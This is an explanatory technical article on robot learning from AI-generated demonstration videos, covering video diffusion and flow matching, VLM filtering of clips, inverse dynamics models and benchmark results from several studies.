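# Generating a video from a language prompt and tracking it as a synthetic demonstration

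## From an instruction to a demonstration nobody gave

A robot, or an agent in a simulator, can learn a task from a video of somebody doing it, but somebody first has to perform the task on camera in a setting close to the robot's own. Since the early 2020s, researchers have worked on a substitute for this recording. They give the instruction to a *video generator*, a pretrained model that produces video from a text prompt and usually a given first image, and use the resulting clip as the example to copy. Such a clip is a *synthetic demonstration*, a video of a performance that never took place. Other software recovers the motion in the clip and converts it into commands for a particular robot. Some systems generate only a *goal image*, a single picture of the scene as it should look after the task or the next step.

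Patel, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tried this with the command "pour water on the plant" in *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations*. Their setup has a robot arm, a fixed camera beside it, a watering can within reach and a plant. The system starts with a photograph of the scene, a matching depth reading and the command. Nobody has shown the arm how to pour or written code that defines pouring.

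### Rewards and demonstrations

An *action* is one command to the robot, such as a small change in each joint's angle plus an order to open or close the gripper. A *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. To water the plant, the system needs a policy, or at least one good sequence of actions.

In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds its policy by trial and error. Each step yields a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so that the expected total grows:

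$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, uses this form and calls hand-crafted rewards brittle.

The pouring task shows why a good reward is hard to design. Patel and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the spout of the can was above the plant at the end. That works for a human judge watching a robot copy an entire pour, but it would not work as a reward, because an arm could earn full reward by holding the can upright over the plant and never tipping it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes both the difficulty of designing good rewards and the risk that an optimiser will exploit a flawed one in ways its designer did not want. A reward that works in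 one environment may also be useless in another, which *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives as one reason to specify tasks in text.

*Imitation learning* starts from examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. A policy is fitted to pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it, so that it predicts the action from the state without needing a reward function. Collecting these pairs is laborious because a person usually has to steer the robot by remote control. Patel and colleagues mention an earlier system that required 1,822 such demonstrations for four tasks.

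Ordinary video can't directly replace those pairs because it shows states but contains no motor commands. A clip of someone watering plants, for example, doesn't include the commands a robot arm would need to do the same.

### How noise becomes a video

Most current generators use diffusion or its close relative, flow matching. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as similar enough to explain only diffusion. Diffusion training adds random noise to a real clip and teaches a network to predict that noise, so that a sampler can later remove it. Flow matching is easier to write down, and *Wan* (2025), the technical report for an open video generator, describes it in three lines.

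Let $x_1$ be a real clip and $x_0$ an array of pure noise of the same size. Pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and blend them:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the blend travels in a straight line from noise to clip, with constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network $u$ receives only the blend, the time and a condition $c$, which in this case is an encoding of the caption. Training minimises the error in its estimate of that velocity:

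$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|u(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2$$

Many clips could have produced the same noisy blend, so the estimate with the least squared error is the average direction towards all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. Conditioning on a caption narrows the set of likely clips. If the caption is "a person waters a plant", clips of traffic drop out of the average.

Generation runs the process without a real clip. The sampler starts with fresh noise, uses the network to compute a direction, moves the array a short way in that direction, and repeats. Wan typically takes around 50 steps. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so the same prompt can produce a clip of a right hand lifting the can, a left hand lifting it, or a hand picking up the plant by mistake.

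To save computation, Wan does all this in a compressed space, where a separate network has shrunk the clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 21 frames of 160 by 90. At 16 frames a second, 81 frames last about five seconds, the length of the clips Wan was trained on. That is long enough to show a pour but short for "make tea".

The network also conditions on the photograph. In Wan's image-to-video version, according to *ARGUS* (2026), the network's input has 36 channels: 16 hold the noisy clip, 16 hold the encoded photograph, and 4 hold a mask that marks the first frame as known. Text is optional in principle. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) applies the same objective to driving footage with only the first frame as the condition. The network has to learn to condition on the first frame during training.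 When Du and colleagues fixed the first frame only at sampling time, the later frames drifted far from the photograph.

First-frame conditioning makes the clip useful to a robot because the video shows the actual can and plant in the robot's scene, viewed from the camera that took the first frame, whereas a video found online would show someone else's kitchen.

Samplers can also adjust how strongly the conditions influence the output, using classifier-free guidance. The sampler runs the network with and without the conditions, then amplifies the difference. Du and colleagues combine the two outputs as $(1+\omega)\,s_{\text{cond}} - \omega\,s_{\text{uncond}}$, where $\omega$ is the guidance weight.

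Training makes the generator's output more like the footage in its training set, so the generator learns physics only to the extent that the footage shows it. The loss has no term for gravity or for whether water reaches the soil. Mei and colleagues report that objects in generated videos appear, vanish or deform, and that generators follow instructions poorly, especially in long clips.

### Copying the clip or scoring the robot

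In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test two ways the same generator can help a robot. In what they call visual planning, the system samples a video of the task and converts it into actions. In policy supervision, the agent acts first, then the video model evaluates the resulting frames against the text to produce a reward for reinforcement learning. Using a pretrained model to rate the agent's own behaviour is called *direct scoring*.

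In the watering can example, copying requires a video of a complete pour before the arm moves. With scoring, the arm makes many attempts, most of them bad, and the ratings have to distinguish slightly better failures from slightly worse ones.

The two also require different access to the model. Copying needs only finished clips, which any commercial service sells. Scoring footage with a diffusion model requires running its network on the agent's own frames, which a service that returns only clips does not allow.

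Some systems that copy a clip also use reinforcement learning, but their *tracking reward* is based on how closely an attempt follows the motion recovered from the clip, whereas direct scoring judges the attempt only against the sentence.

### Two factors

Copying splits a hard problem in two. Let $o$ be the photograph, $\ell$ the instruction, $v$ a video and $a$ a sequence of actions. Then

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \int p(a \mid v)\; p(v \mid o, \ell)\; dv$$

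In practice, the system samples one video from the generator, $p(v \mid o, \ell)$, instead of computing the integral, and then obtains actions from $p(a \mid v)$. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this plan-then-act in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* and contrast it with models that predict frames and actions jointly.

The video factor needs no action labels because it contains no action variable. It relates an image and a sentence to later images, so a captioned video is a complete training example, with the first frame as $o$, the caption as $\ell$ and the remaining frames as $v$. The geranium clip can therefore train this factor, though it is no use for behaviour cloning. Luo and colleagues base their method on this observation because it lets them use a planner pretrained on internet video.

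Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, set out what the split buys by writing the same joint distribution in two ways, one time step at a time:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell) = \underbrace{p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)}_{\text{video planner}}\ \underbrace{p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, o_{t+1})}_{\text{video to action}} = \underbrace{p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_t)}_{\text{world model}}\ \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)}_{\text{policy}}$$

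The right-hand version is more familiar in robotics. Its world model predicts what an action will do, and its policy picks actions for the task. Both contain $a_t$, so both have to learn from scarce recordings of one particular robot, even to learn that one waters a plant by tipping the spout over the soil. In the left-hand version, this knowledge is in the video planner and can come from the web. The other factor infers which action was taken from what the camera showed before and after it. The answer hardly depends on whether the robot is watering plants or stacking cups, so Ryu and colleagues call this factor task-agnostic. They train it without expert labels. Their agent tries to follow the generated plan, mostly fails at first, and learns from its own record of which action led to which frame. This requires an environment where the agent can fail repeatedly without serious consequences,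 and their experiments use games and simulated control tasks.

By the chain rule of probability, the action factor in the left-hand version should also be conditioned on the instruction $\ell$. Dropping $\ell$ assumes that the instruction adds no information about the action once the frames are known. This is nearly true for the path of the can, but less true for how hard the gripper squeezes the handle, since a firm grip and a weak one can look the same until the can slips.

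The gap is larger when the clip shows a person, as clips from general-purpose generators often do. A human hand has no joint angles that an arm with a two-finger gripper could reproduce, so $p(a \mid v)$ has to map human motion to robot actions. *CASTER* (Dai, Bharadhwaj and Losey, 2026) distinguishes two ways a sampled video can fail. The motion may suit the task but be impossible for this robot, or it may be physically plausible but not do what the sentence asked. Many models that generate visually convincing video have near-zero success on a benchmark that checks whether a clip yields an executable movement, according to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, a news report on a survey of the field.

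Researchers have built the action factor in several ways. One uses an *inverse dynamics model* (IDM), a network that infers the action linking two successive observations. Another tracks points on the watering can, or its position and orientation, through the clip, then converts that path into motion the robot can perform, a step called *retargeting*. A third trains a policy to imitate the clip, with the generated video or the recovered motion as its input or its target. The choice determines how much robot data the whole system needs. An IDM has to learn from frames paired with actions, while tracking can use geometry to compute the gripper's motion from the can's once the gripper holds the can firmly.

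### From robot footage to off-the-shelf generators

The earliest systems did not rely on a general video generator to depict a robot's workspace. DALL-E-Bot, a forerunner from 2022, used a web-scale image model to make a goal image. In 2023 Du and colleagues followed with UniPi. They trained its video model on 14 million captioned videos and large image collections, then on robot footage from a dataset of about 7,200 clips, and used a separate IDM to obtain the actions. AVDC later computed the robot's path geometrically from the motion between frames. Systems still depended on robot data for the generator, the policy or both. In April 2025 Luo and colleagues were still adapting a pretrained generator with small amounts of footage from the target environment and training their IDM on labelled trajectories. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues took the commercial generators Sora and Kling unmodified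 and used no robot demonstrations, although they had to scan each object beforehand to give their tracker a 3D model of it. In October 2026 Dai and colleagues specified in their problem statement that the generator is a black box that nobody may fine-tune or inspect. They also prompt it for human hands, because robots are rare in the video used to train such models. Some newer policies take a demonstration clip as part of their input, and one of them, Zero-WAM, generates that clip itself. *Entangle* (2026) points out that the robot may not follow the clip, because the predicted actions may reflect general cues about the task and ignore the particular way it is done in the clip.

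## Generating the video or goal image and rejecting bad ones

The designer of such a system must decide how much of the task to generate, what should appear to perform it, and whether to train the generator further. Some of the output will be useless whatever the designer chooses, so the system must also detect bad clips before the arm moves.

### How much of the task to draw

A video of the whole task carries the most information. For the watering can, it shows the route to the plant, the angle of the spout and how long the can stays tipped. It is also the hardest to generate, because the can has to keep its shape throughout the clip.

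Patel and colleagues considered whether generating a full video is wasteful. They compared their system, RIGVid, with ReKep, which doesn't generate one. ReKep uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, to specify how a few marked points in the scene should relate, such as the spout being above the plant. A solver then searches for a motion that satisfies those relations. Over four tasks (pouring water, lifting the lid off a pot, placing a spatula in a pan and sweeping trash into a dustpan), RIGVid succeeded in 85% of trials and ReKep in 50%. Most of ReKep's failures came from badly placed points. On the pot, for instance, no point was on the lid's handle. Better points might close much of the gap, so the result is stronger evidence against ReKep's compact plan than against compact plans in general.

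One clip is too short for a task like making tea. Ajay, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Foundation Models for Hierarchical Planning*, split long tasks into steps and generate a short video for each. In their system, HiP, a language model proposes several candidate next steps from the wording of the task alone. If the task is to pack a computer mouse and some shoes, it may propose packing the mouse when the mouse is already in the box. HiP therefore looks for the step $w$ that suits both the task $g$ and the current image $x$:

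$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\ \Big[\log p_{\text{LLM}}(w \mid g) + \log \frac{p(x \mid w, g)}{p(x \mid g)}\Big]$$

The first term is the step's log-probability under the language model. The second is high when the scene looks like one in which that step comes next. Ajay and colleagues estimate this second term with a classifier trained to pick the correct step from a list, given the image. A video diffusion model then generates a clip of the chosen step, and an IDM infers the actions from the clip.

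Ajay and colleagues tested HiP in simulation on combinations of objects and colours absent from its training tasks. It completed 72.8% of the block-painting and stacking tasks and 75.4% of the packing tasks. A planner built like UniPi, which generates one video for the whole task, completed 35.3% and 44.2%. In a simulated kitchen the gap was narrower, 83.5% of subtasks against 73.4%, with standard errors above ten points. Splitting the task also adds a source of error, because the planner can choose the wrong steps. When the experimenters supplied the correct steps, success at packing rose to 92.3%, about 17 points higher than when HiP chose them. The video models were small ones that Ajay and colleagues trained themselves, and a stronger generator might gain less from splitting the task.

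Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, drop the video altogether. Their system, SuSIE, fine-tunes an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to turn the camera's current picture into a goal image of the same scene slightly later in the task. Ordinary captioned video supplies the training pairs. For a frame $s_i$ with caption $\ell$, the target is a later frame $s_j$:

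$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(s_j \mid s_i, \ell)\big], \qquad j \sim U\big([\,i+k_{\min},\ i+k_{\max})\big)$$

Here $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$ set how far ahead the goal lies. It has to be far enough ahead that reaching it makes progress, but close enough for the robot to reach. A second network, a goal-reaching policy $\pi(a \mid s_i, s_j)$, learns by behaviour cloning which action leads from the current image towards a nearby goal image. The policy never receives the instruction. At run time, SuSIE generates a goal image, runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, takes a new picture and generates the next goal, repeating this throughout the task.

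A policy's success can depend heavily on how far ahead its goal image is. Black and colleagues trained a comparison policy on goals as far off as the end of the task and gave it a real photograph of the finished task. With a light, slippery plastic bell pepper almost as wide as the gripper, this policy succeeded in 5% of trials, while SuSIE, which used generated images of nearer goals, succeeded in 50%. A nearby goal image can show where the gripper should be when it grasps the pepper, which a photograph of the pepper already in the pot leaves out.

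In the same experiments, UniPi averaged between 0% and 5% in each of three real scenes, where SuSIE averaged 87%, 50% and 88%. Black and colleagues attribute UniPi's poor results to inconsistencies between its video frames. UniPi's original pretrained model was proprietary, so they had to rebuild UniPi without it. The results therefore reflect what an open video model could do in 2023 and are a poor guide to current generators.

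Regardless of the year, though, SuSIE has the advantage that imaginary items in the background of a goal image do little harm, because its policy attends mainly to the gripper and the target object. But the policy needs robot data, about 60,000 trajectories in this case. And because Black and colleagues train the image editor and the policy separately, the editor can generate a goal image showing a position that the policy can't reach.

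### Hands, robot arms and objects moving alone

A clip of a robot arm most closely matches what the robot has to do, and an inverse dynamics model (IDM) trained on robot footage can decode actions from it directly. But general-purpose video generators are trained on little robot footage, so Dai and colleagues prompt for human hands, and RIGVid's clips also show hands. Both systems then keep only the motion of the objects, so the robot's lack of fingers matters only when it has to grip something. Other systems generate the object moving with nobody in view, which prevents a hand from hiding the object but doesn't show where to hold it.

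In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well generators do when they have to draw the robot. They gave eight models a starting image and an instruction for each of 101 simulated kitchen tasks. For the general-purpose generators, they tracked the gripper and the object through each clip, estimated depth, and had a simulated arm carry out the recovered motion. SeedDance 2.0 completed the most tasks, at 16.5%, followed by Kling 3.0 at 14.6% and Wan 2.7 at 13.6%. Cosmos Policy, a video model that was trained on robot data and outputs its own actions, completed 10.2% or 10.7% depending on the camera view.

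The generators only partly explain these low figures. When Zhao and colleagues used recordings of successful robot runs instead of generated videos, the success rate was still only 60.4%, though it rose to 98.1% with exact depth from the simulator. The gap between 16.5% and 60.4% is still large, and most of the failed trials involved grasps or arm movements that no physical robot could make. Kling 3.0 was the only model to complete any multi-stage tasks, such as opening a drawer and then taking something out, and it completed 6.2% of them.

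### Using a generator as it comes or training it further

A frozen generator needs no training data, and its user can replace it whenever a better one appears. *Veo-Act* (2026), which combines generated videos with an IDM and a robot policy, swapped Google's Veo-3.1-fast for Seedance 2.5 and got comparable success in the two settings it tested. However, the user can influence the output only through the photograph, the prompt and a few settings. Patel and colleagues report that it helped to have a clean background, few irrelevant objects, large objects seen from a natural human viewpoint, one obvious task in the scene, and a short prompt. They also used the negative prompt "fast motion" to discourage hurried movements.

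Training the generator is another option, but the kind of training matters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on footage from the same simulated kitchens, leaving out the test tasks. The clips came to look more like robot footage, but task success only rose from 4.4% to 4.9% after 2,000 training steps and was back at 4.4% after 7,000. *EVA* (2026) uses an IDM to reward a generator for motion that a robot could execute. This raised mean success by 6.48% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, with gains on 18 of 21 tasks. The two experiments used different benchmarks and different ways of recovering actions, so they don't establish which kind of training works better. But the results fit how generators learn. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards resemblance to the footage, and a clip can closely resemble robot footage even when the gripper closes a centimeter short of the handle.

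With access to the network, a user can also steer a clip while it is being generated. HiP includes a classifier trained to distinguish real clips from clips with shuffled frames, and its gradient nudges each denoising step towards clips the classifier would label real. Ajay and colleagues found that this helped slightly. A user who can only buy finished clips has to wait until a clip is generated before inspecting it and deciding whether to discard it.

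### Four frames and a yes-or-no question

Generated videos often have flaws that justify rejecting them. *Veo-Act* examined 28 failures among 90 simulated runs and traced 21 of them to the video, which either showed the robot going for the wrong object or contained severe visual errors.

RIGVid filters each generated clip by stacking four evenly spaced frames from top to bottom in one image and prompting a VLM to check whether a visible hand performs the action in the command. In one example from Patel and colleagues, the VLM rejects a clip in which a hand holds a spatula but leaves it on the table beside the pan. After a rejection, the system generates another clip, up to five in total. If all five are rejected, it uses the fifth.

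Patel and colleagues name two different OpenAI models as the filter. They name GPT-4o in the method description and alongside the pass rates, but GPT o1 in the prompt appendix and in the comparison with human judgement. They may therefore have measured the accuracy of a different filter from the one that produced the pass rates.

On whether a clip was correct, o1's answers had a correlation with human judgements of 0.91 for pouring, lifting and placing and 0.66 for sweeping, an average of 0.84. In most of its errors, the filter discarded a good clip.

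Standard video metrics did much worse. Patel and colleagues tried two from VBench++, a suite for evaluating generated video. The first measures how well a clip matches its text, and its correlation with the human judgements averaged 0.34. The second measures whether the objects in the starting image keep their appearance. Its correlation averaged 0.37 and was slightly negative for placing the spatula. Nothing moved in many of the failed clips, and such clips can score well on the second metric because an object that never moves keeps its appearance. The text metric even scored Kling v1.5's clips slightly above real videos of people doing the tasks.

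### What filtering and retrying achieve

Pass rates differ widely between generators. Every clip from Sora failed. Its videos looked cinematic, but the camera shifted, or objects moved or were replaced partway through. The two versions of Kling did better, as the table shows. The columns for five tries are calculated from the pass rates, and the last two columns give RIGVid's success on the real robot with clips from v1.6.

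| Task | Kling v1.5 pass rate | At least one pass in five | Kling v1.6 pass rate | At least one pass in five | Robot success, unfiltered | Robot success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 52.6% | 98% | 83% | over 99.9% | 80% | 100% |
| Lifting | 27.7% | 80% | 66% | 99.5% | 60% | 80% |
| Placing | 4% | 18% | 55% | 98% | 50% | 90% |
| Sweeping | 2% | 10% | 45% | 95% | 20% | 70% |

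If each clip passes with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For sweeping with Kling v1.6, the chance that at least one of five clips passes the filter is $1 - 0.55^5$, or about 95%, and the system needs 2.1 clips on average. With Kling v1.5, the chance is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%. The system would generate 4.8 clips on average, and nine times out of ten the arm would still copy a video the filter had rejected. With a generator this weak, it would be better to stop and report failure.

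Treating attempts at one scene as independent is reasonable, because each starts from fresh noise. The assumption fails when the pass rate is averaged over many scenes. Suppose a generator passes 90% of the time in half of all kitchens and never in the other half. Its average pass rate is 45%, but five attempts per kitchen raise that to only about 50%, because retrying doesn't help in the kitchens where it never passes.

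Retries also don't make an accepted clip more trustworthy, because that depends on the filter and on how often the generator produces good clips. For example, if a filter accepts 90% of good clips and 2% of bad ones (invented figures), fewer than 3% of the accepted clips will be bad when 45% of the generator's clips are good. When only 2% are good, about half of the accepted clips will be bad, however many times the system tries.

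Kling v1.6 was good enough for filtering to help, raising the average success rate over the four tasks from 52.5% to 85% (last two columns of the table). This is about the gain one would expect if the filter only removed clips that would have failed anyway. Multiplying each task's pass rate by the success rate on clips that passed predicts success rates of 83%, 53%, 50% and 32% without filtering. The actual rates were 80%, 60%, 50% and 20%, though with only ten videos per task, one trial changes a measured rate by ten points.

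Real videos of people doing the tasks also gave 85% when the system had to estimate their depth, as it does for generated clips. Patel and colleagues conclude that filtered videos work as well as real ones, but with 40 trials on each side, the data are also consistent with a true difference of about 15 points either way. Real videos recorded with a depth camera gave 100%, so they were still better than generated ones. Apart from one object that slipped, every failure on the filtered clips came from errors in estimated depth.

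### Valid clips that the robot cannot use

A filter that checks whether the task gets done may still accept clips whose motion is too inaccurate to copy. Dai and colleagues ran CASTER with four open video generators. CASTER refines the motion from the clips in a simulation before the robot moves. Each generator made 20 clips for each of four tasks: moving a banana into a pan, pouring from a kettle, piling up blocks and stacking bowls. Another VLM, Qwen3.5, scored how well each clip followed the instruction, and clips scoring at least 0.75 counted as valid.

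| Generator | Valid clips out of 80 | Robot success |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 71 | 76.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 55 | 79.8% |
| LTX-2.3 | 52 | 47.6% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 1 | 0% |

Wan 2.2 produced 16 more valid clips than HunyuanVideo-1.5 but did no better on the robot. LTX-2.3 produced almost as many valid clips as HunyuanVideo-1.5, but its success rate on the robot was 32 points lower, about three times the standard error of the difference.

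Dai and colleagues suggest that additional valid clips may add little because they repeat the same motion. They also suspect that clips that pass the check can still differ in how accurately they show the movements that matter for the task. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts a trial as a failure when the task has too few valid clips to run it. This rule nearly guaranteed that CogVideoX1.5 would score zero, and it could explain part of LTX-2.3's result if that model's valid clips were concentrated in two or three of the tasks. The published totals combine all four tasks, so they can't rule this out.

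Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer commercial models. Two VLMs, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus, rated the physical plausibility of every clip. Across the generators and their variants, the correlation between average plausibility and task success was −0.03. They draw the stronger conclusion that visual quality is an unreliable predictor of whether a robot can execute a clip.

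Their tables support a narrower conclusion. The near-zero correlation depends heavily on LTX 2.3, which the VLMs ranked first for plausibility but which came last in execution. Without it, the correlation is about 0.5. Four human annotators who also rated clips ranked LTX 2.3 last for plausibility. The annotators' plausibility ratings correlate with task success at about 0.6, and their guesses about whether the robot would succeed correlate at about 0.9. These correlations are based on only eleven averages, but they suggest that the clips contained visible signs of trouble that the VLMs missed.

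The finding is also a correlation between averages, which helps with choosing a generator but doesn't show whether a VLM can pick the better of two clips from the same generator. RIGVid's filter depends on that ability, and Patel and colleagues' results suggest that VLMs often have it, at least when the question is whether the task gets done at all.

Choosing a generator by comparing only the videos is therefore risky. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) uses the VLM Qwen to score clips of robots, and Veo 3 and Wan 2.5 get similar scores. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated kitchens, however, the newer Veo 3.1 completed 6.9% of tasks and Wan 2.7 completed 13.6%. *TC-IDM* (2026) compares sample clips from Hailuo, Kling, Cosmos2 and WoW-Video-Predict, and favours WoW-Video-Predict for its coherent motion on both easy and hard tasks.

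Even a ranking based on execution may not hold for another system. Using Wan 2.2, Dai and colleagues reached 76.2% success, while Zhao and colleagues reached 4.4%. Dai and colleagues generated videos of human hands, filtered the clips, refined the motion in simulation and tested four tabletop tasks. Zhao and colleagues generated videos of robot arms, used no filter, copied the motion unchanged and tested 101 kitchen tasks. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from generating hands instead of robot arms.

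## Decoding actions with an inverse dynamics model

A clip that passes the filter still contains no motor commands. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) estimates them from the changes between frames. If $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ are successive camera images, the IDM is a function $D$, with learned parameters $\phi$, that returns an estimate of the command that led from one to the other:

$$\hat{a}_t = D_\phi(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

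Its training data come from a robot that logged each command $a_t$ along with the images before and after it. The simplest training objective is the squared error between the estimate and the logged command:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|D_\phi(o_t, o_{t+1}) - a_t\big\|^2$$

To decode a generated clip, the system gives the trained network generated frames in place of recorded ones.

The recordings used to train an inverse dynamics model don't need captions, and the robot doesn't have to accomplish anything in them. Even an arm moving at random above a table produces valid training examples, because each example pairs a command with its visible effect.

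An inverse dynamics model (IDM) can recover an action only from its visible effects. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, which pairs a video generator with an IDM based on a Jacobian, a matrix describing how far each image point moves when a command changes slightly. VERA's decoding gets worse when little moves in the image, and ordinary camera images don't show how hard the robot is pressing.

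Some methods learn from video with no logged commands. According to the survey *From Video to Control* (2026), an encoder compresses the change between two frames into a small code, and another network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code's small size pushes the encoder to keep only what changed. But the code isn't a motor command, so the system still needs some labelled robot data to map the codes to commands.

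Another option is to fit a model of the robot to each frame. Liu, Canberk and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Robot Rendering*, build a 3D model whose rendered image changes smoothly with the robot's joint angles $p$. They then adjust the angles until the rendering $R(p)$ matches the frame $I$:

$$\min_{p}\ \|I - R(p)\|$$

On about 10,000 images of a robot arm, this method recovered joint angles with 32.9% less error than the best earlier one. For generated video, Liu and colleagues show examples of the recovered motion but give no success rate.

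### UniPi

In Du and colleagues' simulated experiments with UniPi, the generator takes the current camera image and the instruction and produces ten small frames spread over the task. Another network adds frames between them to bring the total to twenty. The IDM, a small convolutional network, then outputs six joint positions and a gripper contact signal for each step. A standard controller moves the arm to each set of joint positions in turn.

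Since these commands are target positions, predicting them is similar to estimating the arm's pose from an image. The network Du and colleagues describe takes a single image as input. An IDM that outputs displacements needs two images, or one image and the robot's current position.

Du and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up a white block, dip it in a bowl to colour it, and put it in a stated place, such as to the right of a cyan block. They trained UniPi's video generator on 200,000 videos and its inverse dynamics model on 20,000 videos with logged actions. On instructions not seen in training, UniPi completed 60.1% of tasks that named a container for the block and 46.1% of tasks that named a position relative to another block. The best results from methods that predicted actions without generating video were 13.2% and 9.6%. In another experiment, they trained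 on ten tasks and tested on three others. UniPi's success rates on those three ranged from 45.7% to 75.5%, while those of the best alternatives ranged from 10.5% to 21.7%.

Much of the success depended on the design of the generator. Conditioning it on the first frame raised success at placing blocks in containers from 13.2% to 52.4% on familiar instructions. Generating a coarse video and then filling in the gaps raised success on the relative-position tasks from 39.4% to 53.2%.

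The simulator also made grasping easy. When the contact signal was on, it attached the nearest block to the gripper, so the grasp couldn't slip and the fingers didn't have to be placed exactly.

For real scenes, Du and colleagues evaluated only the generated videos and did not execute the plans on a robot. They trained a classifier to predict from a clip's last frame whether the task was complete. It classified 77.1% of clips as complete when the generator had internet pretraining and 72.6% when it didn't. UniPi showed that generating a video and decoding it with an IDM could work in simulation, but left open whether an IDM could decode generated video of a real robot accurately enough to act on.

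### Open loop, closed loop and action chunks

UniPi ran in *open loop*, meaning it generated one video, decoded all the actions and executed them without taking a new observation. Du and colleagues also describe a *closed-loop* version that generates a new video after every action. They chose open loop to save computation, since a highly realistic video could take a minute to generate.

Small errors can add up in open loop. Suppose the IDM outputs displacements and each one is a millimetre too far to the left. After 100 actions, the gripper is 10 centimetres off. If the errors have random directions, they partly cancel. The typical error along any one axis then grows with the square root of the number of actions, reaching about one centimetre after 100. Errors don't accumulate like this if the IDM outputs target positions, but an open-loop system still can't respond if the can slips.

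*TC-IDM* reports this kind of drift in a comparison of decoders on a real robot. AVDC, which computes the robot's path from the motion between frames, had moderate success on easy tasks, but its errors compounded on longer ones such as putting bread in a drawer. It failed almost entirely on the hard tasks, while AnyPos, another decoder, completed some.

A system can look again more often without making a new video each time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, generate six future frames, each five control steps after the last. For each of these frames, the IDM outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands that it predicts together. Leaving out an extra camera on the robot's wrist, its prediction is

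$$(a_t, \dots, a_{t+m-1}) \sim D_\phi(\,\cdot \mid o_t,\ \hat{o}_{t+m}), \qquad m = 5$$

Here $o_t$ is a real camera image and only $\hat{o}_{t+m}$ is generated, so the IDM starts each chunk from where the arm actually is. After six chunks, or 30 commands, the system generates a new set of frames.

On one consumer graphics card, IRIS takes 0.35 seconds to generate a plan and 0.14 seconds to predict each chunk of commands, so computing 30 commands takes about 1.2 seconds. It is this fast because its generator is small, works at 128 by 128 pixels, and takes three sampling steps. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on videos of the tasks themselves, so it lacks the broad knowledge of a large pretrained model.

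Chunks also make the squared-error objective less suitable. If the arm passes in front of a plant in some recordings and behind it in others, the average path minimizes squared error but goes through the plant. IRIS avoids this with a diffusion model that samples one plausible sequence of actions.

Frames can be too close together as well as too far apart. On LIBERO-Goal, one of four sets of tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, success varied by only 2.9 percentage points when the frames were three, five or eight steps apart, but fell to 33.1% when they were one step apart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nearly identical frames contain too little motion for the IDM to decode, which would be the same weakness as VERA's. Errors also have more chances to accumulate when frames are closer together.

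The wrist camera helps where the fixed camera's view is blocked. IRIS generates only the fixed view, but its IDM also receives the live wrist image. Adding the wrist image raised success over five real tasks from 56.0% to 75.3%, with the largest gains when the robot had to reach a partly hidden plate or close a microwave door. In simulation, generating future wrist images as well did 20.8 points worse than IRIS. The wrist view moves with the arm, which makes it harder to predict.

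### Why the frames must look like the robot's own footage

An IDM learns a mapping from images of one or more robots to their commands, and can't be relied on to be accurate on images unlike those in its training set. For example, the training data for an IDM trained only on a robot arm doesn't show what to output for a human hand. The generator therefore has to draw the right robot, usually from a familiar camera angle. This is why VERA still needs video of the particular robot to train its generator.

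Visual artefacts also cause problems, even when the generated video shows the right robot. In examples from *EVA*, the inverse dynamics model decodes coherent clips into smooth commands, but it decodes clips with artefacts into commands that jump abruptly, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it.

General-purpose generators do poorly when an IDM trained on real robot data decodes their clips. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) reports success rates of 9.88% for Kling, 2.47% for Hailuo and close to zero for early open models. *WoW* (2025) reports 94.5% success on easy real-world tasks and 75.2% on medium ones, with a generator trained on robot interaction and its own IDM. The tasks and decoders differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training the generator on robot data, but the *WoW* results show that an IDM can decode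 generated video into actions that work on a real robot.

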